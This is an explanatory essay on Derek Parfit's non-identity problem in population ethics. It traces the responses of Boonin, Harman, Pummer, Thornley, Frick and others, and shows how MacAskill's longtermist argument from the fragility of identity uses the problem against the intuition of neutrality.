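# Parfit's non-identity problem and its role in longtermist arguments

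## The problem as Parfit set it out

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy arises from choices that affect who will exist. Suppose a choice leads to people whose lives are good, but worse than the lives other people would have had if we had chosen differently. Most of us think something is wrong with such a choice. Yet it is hard to say that the choice was bad for the people with the worse lives, because otherwise they would never have existed. The problem is to explain what is wrong with the choice if it was not bad for them.

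The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the problem its name and most of its standard examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Others reached it at about the same time. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka credited Robert M. Adams, Thomas Schwartz and Parfit with independently finding an argument that we have no duty to promote the well-being of any generation beyond the next few. Kavka's article appeared in the same journal issue as Parfit's *Future generations* (1982). The problem is now central to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off they should be. It also matters to longtermism, the view that one of our most important moral tasks today is to make the distant future go better, because the existence of the people longtermists worry about depends on what we do now.

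### Why a different policy means different people

The argument starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell. Had our parents conceived a child at another time, a different pair of cells would have met. Parfit put this as the Time-Dependence Claim: if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did, you would never have existed. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly bring a different sperm cell to the same egg, but the resulting child would share some of your genes, and one could argue about whether that child would be you. Specifying a month avoids this dispute because the egg would be different too.

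Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the particular person they are, but Parfit's argument doesn't depend on which view is right. His Time-Dependence Claim is only that you would not in fact have existed if you had not been conceived when you were, which is weaker than saying that you could not have existed. On the Origin View, Kant could have grown only from the pair of cells he did grow from, so the claim follows. On the Descriptive View, what makes someone Kant is a set of distinctive properties, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant could then have had different parents if another couple had produced the author of that book, but no one seriously thinks another couple would have. Believing that would require an extreme version of Tolstoy's view of history, on which someone else would have filled Napoleon's role and invaded Russia in 1812. Looser descriptions,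 such as "his mother's first child", are also implausible as accounts of identity. Parfit was the second of three children, and a description of this kind would imply that if his mother had not conceived when she did, he would have been the person who is in fact his younger sister.

*Persons in Prospect*, a later essay on the same questions, also treats it as fairly uncontroversial that different pairs of cells make different people. It says the controversial claim is the converse, that the same pair would make the same person whatever else happened, and that the non-identity problem presupposes this converse. The argument about future generations seems to need only the first claim.

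Policies change the timing of conceptions on a large scale because they alter the details of people's lives, so that some people marry someone else and others have their children at other times. Even a small disruption can do this. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. The different children born as a result grow up to have children who would not otherwise have existed, and the share of the population that owes its existence to the policy keeps growing until it includes everyone. Parfit's estimate of how long this takes was two centuries in the 1983 paper, three in an early printing of *Reasons and Persons*, and one or two in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), the revised text of the chapter. The argument depends little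 on the exact figure. Parfit invited doubters to ask how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if no one had invented railways and motor cars.

### Bad, but worse for no one

Parfit sorted choices by their effect on the future population. A Same People Choice changes neither who will live nor how many. A Same Number Choice changes who will live but not how many, and a Different Number Choice changes both. In most moral thinking, we assume that we face Same People Choices, but we face fewer of them than we suppose. Parfit thought this assumption harmless when we cannot predict how our choices will affect who will live or how many.

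In one Same People Choice, someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If the person had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt. Leaving the glass clearly harmed the child, even though the child did not yet exist and the injury came a century later. Parfit rejected the economists' habit of discounting future effects at a fixed yearly rate, because at five per cent one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. So the puzzle about future people does not come from their distance in time.

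The non-identity problem arises in cases like this one. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, with effects that last throughout the child's life, though the life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The natural objection, that having a baby now will be worse for her child, is false of the child she has now, because that child would not exist if she waited. The objection is true if "her child" means whichever child she ends up having. Parfit compared this reading to praising a general for always making his the winning side, when he does it by defecting whenever he is about to lose. The praise is true but does not describe military skill. Similarly, if the girl gives "her child" a better start by having a different child, she does not benefit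 the child we were worried about.

Depletion raises the same difficulty for a whole community, which must choose between using up certain resources and conserving them. If it depletes them, the quality of life is slightly higher for the next two centuries than it would have been under Conservation, but then much lower for many centuries, because people have to find substitutes for what is gone. These later people still have lives worth living. Parfit distinguished Greater Depletion, in which they live about as well as we do, from Lesser Depletion, in which they live much better than we do, though not as well as other people would have lived under Conservation.

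Three claims now conflict:

1. What is bad must be bad for someone.
2. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
3. Choosing Depletion is bad, because of the great lowering of the quality of life.

If the community chooses Depletion, that choice is worse for no one who ever lives. Over the next two centuries, the people who would have existed anyway are slightly better off, and those who would not have existed have lives worth living. No one who lives after that would have existed under Conservation, and their lives are also worth living, so Depletion is not worse for them either. If what is bad must be bad for someone, Depletion is therefore not bad. Given the facts about conception, anyone who accepts two of the three claims must reject the third.

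Parfit left open whether existence can benefit a person, because neither answer solves the problem. If causing someone to exist can benefit them, Depletion benefits the later people, and if not, it is merely not worse for them. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that everyone who lives after the choice of Depletion would have reason to be glad of it, so a view that counts only what is worse for those who end up existing has the odd result that Depletion is the better choice.

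Parfit gave up the claim that what is bad must be bad for someone. Some writers prefer to accept that Depletion has no bad effect, and Parfit answered them with a harsher case, the Risky Policy. A community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries, and enjoys a somewhat higher standard of living for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people an incurable disease that kills them at about the age of 40. Until then they are well, and their lives are worth living. None of them would have existed if the community had chosen the safe alternative. The reasoning is the same as for Depletion, but the conclusion that nothing bad has happened is much harder to accept.

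The claim that what is bad must be bad for someone is easily confused with the person-affecting restriction, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. Someone who thinks that existing can benefit a person could keep a version of this restriction and still condemn Depletion, on the grounds that Conservation is better for the people it would create. Parfit noted this possibility in 1984.

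### Why rights are only part of the answer

The girl's choice might be wrong because it violates her child's right to a good start in life. Parfit answered this by citing a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man wrote in anger. His mother had been 14 when she had him, and he granted that they had both struggled at first. But he now had a good life, and he was outraged by the apparent suggestion that things would have gone better without him. Parfit thought that the politician had implied this and was right. But a violated right does not explain why. No one could have given this man a mature mother, so at most his mother wronged him by creating him with a right that nobody could fulfil. Since he is glad to be alive, he could waive that right, and the objection made on his behalf would then fail.

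Parfit accepted that this does not dispose of rights altogether, since some people would not waive theirs. In Greater Depletion, the later people have fewer opportunities than some earlier and later generations, which may matter if people have a right to equal opportunities. The appeal to rights fails in Lesser Depletion, because the later people are much better off than we are and it is hard to think of a plausible theory of rights that entitles them to be even better off.

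To identify the objection to Lesser Depletion, Parfit suggested imagining that human reproduction worked differently, so that the same people would live later whatever we chose. We would then object that we were denying those people much greater benefits for the sake of small benefits to ourselves. This objection appeals to beneficence, our general moral reason to benefit people and protect them from harm. But since our choice actually affects who will live later, we deny no one these benefits, and the objection no longer applies. This leaves a gap in our account of beneficence, which a theory of rights unsurprisingly does not fill.

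*Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives another example, which seems stronger than the letter because it does not depend on how anyone feels about being alive. Another 14-year-old knows that an illness will make her sterile within the year. She has a child now and gives it the same poor start. Most people find little to criticize in this if no one else is worse off. Yet her child's life is just like that of the child whose mother could have waited, and the two children have the same rights. If only the girl who could have waited acted objectionably, the objection must concern what she could have done for a different child.

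### Q and the No-Difference View

Parfit therefore proposed a principle that compares different possible people. The Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, holds that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people are worse off is worse. Q implies that the girl's choice leads to the worse outcome, and that Depletion does too if the same number of people would live under either policy. Q also implies that, even after the girl's child is born, it would have been better if she had waited and someone else had existed instead. People may be reluctant to accept this, but Parfit said that he could accept it about himself if he were the child. It does not mean that the child's existence is bad, and a mother who loves her child need not regret having had them.

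Q ranks the outcomes but doesn't settle whether a lowered quality of life is less bad when it is worse for no particular person. Parfit tested this with the Medical Programs. Two rare conditions, J and K, are the only causes of a certain disability, which is not trivial but leaves life clearly worth living. If a pregnant woman has J, a simple treatment will protect the child she is carrying. K has no treatment, but it always clears up within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid having a child with the disability by postponing conception. There is money for only one screening program. Pregnancy testing would let doctors find and treat J, while preconception testing would let them find K and warn women to wait. Either program would reduce the number of children with the disability each year from 2,000 to 1,000.

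Cancelling pregnancy testing would be worse for 1,000 children a year, because treatment would have cured them. Cancelling preconception testing would leave just as many children with the disability, but it would be worse for none of them, because their parents would otherwise have waited and had different children. Parfit judged the two programs equally worthwhile, and thought preconception testing would be the better program if it prevented a few more cases. These judgments express the No-Difference View, according to which a lowered quality of life is just as bad when it is worse for no particular person.

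Parfit supported this view with an argument as well as an intuition. Either way, 1,000 children a year will have the disability, and Parfit stipulates that none of them knows whether a different decision would have cured them. The fact that a child could have been cured does not make that child's life any worse. The children whom pregnancy testing would cure are luckier than the others, but Parfit could not see why they would have a stronger claim.

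That last step will not persuade everyone. If you think people have a special complaint when we could have helped them and did not, you will say that the curable children have a stronger claim because we could have done something for *them*. In 1984 Parfit reported knowing more people who agreed with him than who did not. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) wrote that he had once assumed most people would accept the No-Difference View, and conceded that they did not yet. Many held what he called a Two-Tier View, on which we have reasons to avoid bad effects that are worse for no particular person, but weaker reasons than if they were worse for particular people. He pointed out that the problem matters either way, because we have less reason to avoid policies like Depletion if the No-Difference View is false, and many moral theories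 need revising if it is true.

### What Q leaves open

Q applies only when the same number of people would live in either outcome, which will seldom be true of large policies. It is also too weak to be the whole explanation, because sharply conflicting principles all imply it. On the Total View, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of well-being, so adding good lives makes an outcome better. On the Average View, the better outcome is the one with more well-being per person. The total is the average multiplied by the number of people, so the two views always rank outcomes alike when that number is fixed, but can rank them differently when it varies. Parfit gave the name "Theory X" to the principle, not yet found, that would imply Q in Same Number Choices and give acceptable answers in other cases.

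The Total View is the obvious candidate, and it easily explains what is wrong with Depletion when the same number of people would exist either way. But it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, if ten billion people each have a welfare level of 100, their total is one trillion, and a little over a trillion people at a level of 1 have a higher total. The Average View avoids this conclusion but fails in other cases. In a world where nearly everyone's life is far worse than nothing, it implies that adding more people in agony would be an improvement, so long as they suffered slightly less than those already there.

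Many people would rather accept the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life is in itself neither good nor bad. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favor making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people. The intuition avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with Q. If having a child now is neither better nor worse than having none, and the same is true of having a happier child later, it is not obvious why having the happier child is better. Parfit found that many theories either solve the non-identity problem but accept the repugnant conclusion, or avoid that conclusion but leave the problem unsolved. He did not find Theory X in *Reasons and Persons*, but he predicted there that it would not take a person-affecting form. He later withdrew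 that prediction.

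## Whether person-affecting ethics can answer the problem

The case of the 14-year-old girl is a puzzle only for someone who holds four claims together: that she acts wrongly in having a child so early, that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, that an act is bad for someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that her child, who would otherwise never have existed, is not worse off. Parfit's first answer was that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone, which is why Q mentions no particular people. Many philosophers prefer to keep the view that this part of morality is about what our acts do to people, so they have to give up one of the other claims.

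### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin gives up the claim that such choices are wrong. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), he imagines Wilma, who could have a healthy child if she accepted the inconvenience of taking some pills. She doesn't take them, and conceives a different child, who has a disability but a life worth living. Boonin grants that her choice is far worse for human well-being overall, but denies that it is wrong, because it is worse for no one. He admits that this conclusion is implausible. The same reasoning permits a version of Parfit's Risky Policy in which toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people, which Boonin calls the Even More Implausible Conclusion.

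Boonin tries to make it easier to accept that Depletion is not wrong. Low well-being is usually a sign that something has made a person worse off, and he thinks we react the same way in the unusual cases where nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers since Parfit have had this distinction clearly in mind and still think Depletion wrong. Boonin also points out that morality does not always require us to do what would be much better. Most of us think it would be good to give a fairly small sum to save a distant child's life, but not wrong to keep the money.

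Parfit answered that the comparison with charity raises the separate question of how much morality can demand of us. To set that question aside, suppose that Wilma could have the healthy child without burdening herself or anyone else, or violating anyone's rights. If she still chooses the much worse outcome, her act seems wrong, and one such case is enough to refute the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. But conserving resources does burden the present generation, and Boonin's comparison still bears on how large a burden we must accept.

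Someone might go further than Boonin and deny that Wilma's choice makes things worse. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, a forum post by Elliott Thornley signed EJT (2024), presents Tomi Francis's argument against this denial. Suppose Adam exists and we can create either Eve or Steve. Adam at welfare level 99 and Eve at 100 is just as good as Adam at 100 and Eve at 99, since the two have only swapped welfare levels. But Adam at 100 and Eve at 99 is better than Adam at 99 and Steve at 1, because it is better for Adam and the new person has a higher welfare level. So Adam at 99 and Eve at 100 is better than Adam at 99 and Steve at 1. Adam is at 99 in both, so the improvement can only come from creating the happier person. Boonin can accept this, because his claim is about which acts are wrong.

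### Harm without making anyone worse off

Elizabeth Harman agrees that Wilma acts wrongly but rejects the comparative account of harm. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) and *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), she argues that an act harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. On this account, Wilma harms her child by conceiving it, and that harm is a reason not to conceive it.

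Explaining the wrong as a harm to the child seems to condemn too many parents. Parfit illustrated this with two cases. Any child Sarah has will carry a disease that has no effect until it kills them at 40. Clare will have a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most of us think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child but that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If harming the child makes Clare's act wrong, it should make Sarah's act wrong too, even though Sarah's only alternative is to have no child.

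Harman replies that the harm is the same in both cases but only Sarah is justified in causing it. The goods in a life can justify the harms that come with it when there is no way to provide such goods without the harms, as in Sarah's case. Clare could have given comparable goods to another child without the harms, so she can't appeal to the goods as a justification. This gives the right verdict on both women, but it relies on what Clare could have done for a child who never exists, and Parfit argued that any solution would have to do this. Harm to the actual child is therefore at most part of the explanation.

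### Existence as a benefit

Parfit's later answer was that coming into existence can be good for a person. At the start of his 2017 paper, he supposes that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when these people die, human history ends. This is worse for no one, so if an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone, nothing bad has happened. Parfit thought this conclusion was deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

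In a recorded talk, Parfit called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles a "serious mistake". Many people reject such principles, and he now thought he could do without them. His new answer assumes that being caused to exist can benefit someone. The usual objection is that an act benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us, and never existing would not have been worse for us. Parfit replied with the case of Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed, but we can't explain this by saying that Sam would have been better off never existing. The explanation is that the suffering is bad for Sam in itself. Parfit argued that if harms can be like this, so can benefits, which he followed Jeff McMahan in calling existential benefits. Someone who accepts such harms but denies such benefits could say at most that we have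 stronger reasons to avoid harming people than to benefit them.

According to Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, because it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people. Clare's child gets forty years of life, and the child she could have had by waiting would have got eighty. Her choice is less good for the child she has than waiting would have been for the other child, though it is not worse for anyone.

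Parfit also argued that comparing how particular people fare leads us astray. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

- Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50.
- Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25.
- Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

If we consider only people who exist in both outcomes being compared, the second outcome is better than the first because Kate lives ten years longer, and the third is better than the second because Ruth lives five years longer. But the total years lived fall from 120 in the first outcome to 85 in the second and 40 in the third. A similar case raises a problem for the Two-Tier View, on which it matters more to benefit people who would exist anyway. In the first outcome, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80; in the second, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60; in the third, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. If we give extra weight to whoever exists in both outcomes being compared,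 the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third, though Parfit thought all three equally good.

Parfit left some room for partiality in what we ought to do. He thought that perhaps we should give a dying man one more year of life rather than cause a later person to exist who would live twenty years longer than whoever would have existed instead. The outcome would still be worse, and if each generation favoured itself like this, together they might wreck the Earth.

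When outcomes differ in how many people exist, "benefiting people more" is ambiguous, and Parfit's Wide Dual Principle uses both senses. An outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total benefit, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. So a population at level 100 is better than one twice the size at level 50, because the total is the same and each person gets more. Of two populations at level 100, the larger is better because the total is greater. When the two considerations conflict, they must be weighed against each other. Parfit compared a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The second group has a hundred times the total well-being, but each member of the first has a thousand times as much as each member of the second, and he thought it plausible that the first outcome is better.

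This doesn't yet avoid the repugnant conclusion, which only requires that *some* larger population would be better. If the second group were a quadrillion people, its total would be a million times greater than the first group's, and the principle doesn't settle that case. Parfit saw this and added a separate belief that no increase in the sum of benefits can make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that we can't test principles of this kind until someone specifies how to balance their parts. This objection has little force for Same Number Choices like Clare's, because the two parts always agree when everyone in an outcome is equally well off. But Parfit's solution does give up the intuition of neutrality, because if existence is a benefit, adding happy people makes the world in one way better.

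### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer (2024) tries to solve the problem while keeping that intuition, at least about what we must do. He agrees with Harman that suffering in a life counts against creating it, even when the life is good overall. But Harman's view has no separate category for reasons that permit an act without requiring it. If happiness has to outweigh suffering as a reason of the same kind, we are under some moral pressure to create happy people for their own sake. Pummer denies that we are, because people who never exist have no complaint.

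Pummer's alternative uses a distinction familiar from rescue cases. If you can save a stranger from a boulder only by losing your legs, the stranger's life gives you a *requiring* reason to act, which would make doing nothing wrong if there were no other considerations. The loss of your legs gives you a *permitting* reason not to act, which can make refusing permissible but not obligatory. He holds that the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. An act is wrong if, on balance, we have a requiring reason to do some alternative and no strong enough permitting reason to do the act instead.

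Suppose we can create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering; Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering; or no one. Amy's suffering is a requiring reason to choose either of the other options over creating her. Her happiness is a strong enough permitting reason to allow creating her rather than no one, but it does not help permit creating her rather than Bobby, because a permitting reason depends on how much more happiness an option contains, and Bobby would be just as happy. So it is wrong to create Amy when we could create Bobby, though it would be permissible if he were not an option, and it is always permissible to create no one.

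The solution works because Amy suffers more. If neither would suffer, and Amy would have 40 years of happiness and Bobby 60, these reasons would not count against creating her. Clare's case is close to this, since the disease has no effects before it kills, and her child mostly misses out on further good years. Pummer thinks philosophers have overlooked the difference between suffering more and having less happiness because they talk only about overall levels of welfare. But many people's judgment about Clare doesn't seem to depend on how painful the child's death will be. Lesser Depletion raises a similar doubt, since later people in that case live much better than we do and may only enjoy less than others would have.

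Pummer also needs a reason to make the same person happier rather than less happy, since otherwise it would be permissible to create Amy with 40 happy years when we could have given her 60. Adding this reason brings back the circle that Parfit found with Tom, Dick and Harry, in which for each option there is another we have more reason to choose, so every option seems wrong. Pummer lists several ways out, such as choosing the option that loses by the smallest margin, but does not commit to one.

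### A third option for narrow views

Pummer's proposal is one of many views on which, other things being equal, we may decline to create a person who would have a good life. These views differ on whether we may create Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, when we could instead create Bobby, with a wonderful one at level 100. Narrow person-affecting views, such as Boonin's, permit us to create either. Wide person-affecting views require us to choose Bobby if we create either of them. Pummer's view is narrow when the two lives differ only in happiness and wide when Amy would suffer more.

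Parfit's wide principles differ from wide person-affecting views, despite the similar name, because he did not leave us free to create no one. He thought that people who lived for a thousand years would act wrongly if they ended human history. Thornley nonetheless lists Parfit's 2017 paper among defences of wide views.

Thornley's argument against narrow views adds one option to the choice:

| Option | Amy's level | Bobby's level |
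|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may leave her at 1 when we could have raised her to 10 and created another person with a good life at the same level. If creating both is permissible, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 merely to add Amy's mediocre life, and the case gets worse the higher we set Bobby's level in the second option. If neither is permissible, we must create Bobby alone. But a narrow view permits creating Amy when creating Bobby is the only alternative, so adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

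Defenders of narrow views can best defend the last of these verdicts. Morgenbesser's change of mind is funny because cherry pie has no bearing on the merits of the other two. But if we could have created both, Amy could have been better off, which gives her a complaint she didn't have before. In *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, Roberts (2017) defends a similar idea about value, that whether one outcome is worse than a second can depend on what happens in a third. Parfit rejected this idea about the goodness of outcomes but accepted something like it about acts. We may either risk our life to save a stranger or decline to do so. But if we could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one.

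Parfit's example is not quite parallel, because saving two people is permissible, whereas the option that changes the verdict on Amy is wrong. We could tell Amy that we could have made her better off only by wronging Bobby, and it isn't obvious that she would still have much of a complaint. This verdict still seems the least objectionable one for a narrow view, and it follows from Pummer's principles if the levels stand for happiness alone. Amy's gain is a requiring reason to create both rather than Amy alone, Bobby's much larger gain is a requiring reason to create Bobby alone rather than both, and there are no permitting reasons on the other side.

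### One choice or two for wide views

Wide views escape this problem because they never permit creating Amy instead of Bobby. Some treat the two as counterparts, as though they were the same person, so that creating Amy counts as leaving "that person" at 1 instead of 100. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a view of this kind. But Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that if existing can't be better for a person than never existing, wide views require us to create the happier person even though this is better for no one. That is hard to reconcile with the person-affecting restriction, which was much of the appeal of such views.

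In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Johann Frick (2014) tries to solve the non-identity problem while holding that a life's being good gives us no reason to create it. To motivate this position, he compares creating people to making promises. We have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them, but if we are going to make one, we have reason to make one we can keep.

Thornley objects that wide views go wrong when the births come one after the other. First we choose whether to create Amy at level 1, and that decision is final. Later we choose whether to create Bobby at level 100. Wide views permit either option in each choice taken alone, since they allow us to create people with good lives or to create no one. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had chosen Amy over Bobby in a single choice, which is wrong on wide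 views.

Suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy and pulling another prevents Bobby from existing. A wide view might permit us to pull first one and then the other. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, we face a single choice between Amy and Bobby, and the view implies that pulling both is wrong. It is hard to see why tying the levers together should make this difference.

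Or a wide view might forbid the sequence. In that case, if a friend asks you whether to have a child, you need to know about any earlier decisions they made about having children. If they once had a less happy child, they may now be obliged to have this one. If they once declined to have a child who would have been even happier, they may be forbidden to have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

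A wide view also cannot avoid both kinds of dependence. If tying the levers makes no difference, pulling both is wrong even when they are separate, so it is wrong to pull the second after pulling the first. If past choices make no difference either, it is wrong to pull the second lever even when we never pulled the first. But pulling only the second lever is just declining to create Bobby, which wide views permit.

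In a comment on the post, Lukas Gloor defends a middle way that depends on the agent's attitude. On this view, creating someone at level 1 when you could easily have created someone at 100 shows that you didn't give possible people even minimal consideration. But someone who has a child at 20, rather than waiting fifteen years for a technology that would make a later child much happier, need not have been careless. This fits how most people think about having children. Thornley had already considered a similar view in the post, based on the agent's intentions. Thornley accepted that intentions often affect how much we should blame someone, but doubted that they ever affect whether an act is permissible.

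Another defence is that any mistake came before you created Amy, when you should have committed yourself to creating Bobby later. Once Amy exists without that commitment, you can no longer choose between them, and you are again free not to create Bobby. Thornley answers that the commitment would do nothing for Amy, and that it could be better for Bobby only if existing is better for him than never existing, which suggests a duty to create him in any case. Past choices do often change what we ought to do, as when we have made a promise, but then we owe the promised act to someone, whereas Amy gains nothing if we go on to create Bobby.

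Thornley concludes that neutrality is false even as a claim about what we may do, and that, other things being equal, we are *required* to create people who would have good lives. Other things are rarely equal for actual parents, who bear most of the burdens of having children. But his conclusion implies that a couple would act wrongly if they could have a happy child without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Someone who finds it easier to believe that a duty can depend on earlier choices has reason to accept that dependence and keep a wide view.

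## MacAskill's argument from the fragility of identity

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to argue for longtermism from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He describes these premises as simple and not particularly controversial. They are easier to accept than the claim that we are required to create happy people, which few would take as a starting point. The second premise rests mostly on arithmetic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill estimates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about a thousand future people for every person alive today.

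The intuition of neutrality threatens this case because whether those people exist depends partly on us. If adding a person with a good life is neither good nor bad, it is no loss in itself if the thousand never exist, and their number gives us no reason to ensure that they do. In chapter 8 of the book, MacAskill argues that neutrality also undermines longtermism's other aim, that later people live well, whoever they turn out to be, even though the two seem compatible. He concludes that we should reject neutrality.

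### From a trip to the cinema to climate policy

The argument has five steps:

1. Identity is fragile: a slight change in when a couple conceive changes which child they have.
2. So almost any policy with long-run effects changes who will live in the far future.
3. If adding people with good lives is neither good nor bad, then replacing one set of far-future people with a happier set does not make the far future better.
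4. So, on the intuition of neutrality, no such policy makes the far future better, and that includes climate policy.
5. That is absurd, so the intuition of neutrality is false.

Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, support the first two steps with a calculation. If you drive to the cinema to use a coupon for a free film, you affect the traffic and slightly change the day for thousands or tens of thousands of people. An average life lasts about 30,000 days and an average person has about two children, so Wiblin and Harris estimate that affecting 7,500 days probably changes the exact timing of a conception. That threshold looks a little low, because two children in 30,000 days is one for every 15,000, but a drive that affects tens of thousands of people passes 15,000 too. About 200 million sperm compete at each conception, so if the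 timing shifts by a fraction of a second, a different one almost certainly fertilizes the egg. The change then spreads as it did after the miners' strike, and within one or two centuries it reaches almost everyone alive.

Parfit specified a month to avoid disputes about whether the same egg, fertilized by a different sperm, would produce a different person. In MacAskill's argument, such disputes matter only for the first few children affected, because the later disturbances also change which eggs are fertilized and which couples meet.

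MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen use the same facts in what they call the paralysis argument. They argue that your drive will also change who dies young in car crashes, killing many people early and saving about as many others. They conclude that if causing harm is worse than allowing it, and harms count for more than equal benefits, we ought to do whatever comes closest to doing nothing.

If one drive can do this, a climate policy that changes how millions of people work and travel will do it much faster. The third step is open to question. Suppose that some centuries from now, ten billion people will live at a welfare level of 80 with the policy, or ten billion different people will live at 40 without it. If adding people with good lives does not change the value of an outcome, then each of these futures is exactly as good as one in which nobody lives at that time, and so the two are equally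 good.

The person-affecting restriction leads to the same conclusion without the intermediate step about an empty future. The policy is better for none of these people, so under the restriction it makes nothing better, unless existing can itself be a benefit. But someone could be neutral about adding people without accepting the restriction, and the argument would then need that step.

Almost everyone will agree that the conclusion is absurd. Even Boonin, who denies that Depletion is wrong, grants that choices of this kind can be far worse for human well-being. Yet MacAskill allows in the book that someone who accepts neutrality might still think it very important to make the future good for as long as civilization lasts. Such a person would be confused if the argument refuted every form of neutrality, but need not be if there is a form on which adding a good life does not leave the value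 exactly the same.

### Equal, or on a par

MacAskill's second argument explicitly includes the option of having no child. A couple are thinking of having a child, but the woman has a vitamin deficiency. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, sets out their three options: to have no child, to conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or to wait until she has taken supplements and have a child who won't. Neutrality implies that having either child is just as good as having no child, and therefore that the two children are equally good options. But the couple clearly ought to wait if nothing else is at stake, so neutrality must be false.

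In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a review of the book in *Boston Review*, Kieran Setiya rejects the inference. He understands neutrality to mean that having a child with a good enough life is *on a par* with having none, rather than equally good. The term comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. If two options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other, but options that are on a par may remain so after a small improvement. For example, Setiya says that being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, and that this could remain true if philosophers got a raise, even though being a well-paid philosopher is better than being a badly paid one. Similarly, having either child can be on a par with having none, even though having the healthy child is better than having the child with migraines.

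This blocks the deduction, and it blocks the climate version too, because both futures could be on a par with the empty one without being equal to each other. But Setiya shows only that a neutral view can rank the healthy child higher, and the analogy doesn't give a reason to. A raise is better for the philosopher who gets it, whereas waiting is not better for the child with migraines, who would never exist, or, on the usual view, for the healthy child. So a defender of neutrality who accepts Setiya's reply still has to solve the non-identity problem. Wide person-affecting views are one attempt, with the drawbacks that Thornley describes.

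Wolfendale similarly objects that MacAskill treats every obligation as a matter of picking the highest-ranked outcome and so overlooks conditional obligations. The couple may have no obligation to have a child, but if they have one, they should do so in the way that avoids migraines. This is close to Frick's comparison with promises. A conditional obligation is a more natural explanation of what the couple should do than a ranking of three outcomes, but it leaves open whether the world is better if they wait.

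In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell objects that Setiya dismisses the Total View for implying the repugnant conclusion without mentioning that neutrality has troubling implications of its own. On a neutral view, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for the people alive today could more than make up for the loss of everyone who would have come later. For readers who find the party tempting because they would be at it, Chappell suggests imagining that Cleopatra had made this choice. Chappell does not defend MacAskill's inference. When a reader accuses Setiya of ignoring transitivity in the comments under the post, Chappell points out that parity is not supposed to be transitive.

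Chappell argues that neutrality doesn't solve the problem of the repugnant conclusion either. We would like to say that utopia is better than a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and also that it is better than the rock. The Total View implies only the second claim. Neutrality implies neither, since it puts utopia merely on a par with the vast population. A defender of neutrality could add a principle that ranks utopia higher, much as Setiya ranks the healthy child higher, but that principle would also need its own justification. Chappell is more hopeful about variable-value views, on which extra good lives add value but add less as the population grows.

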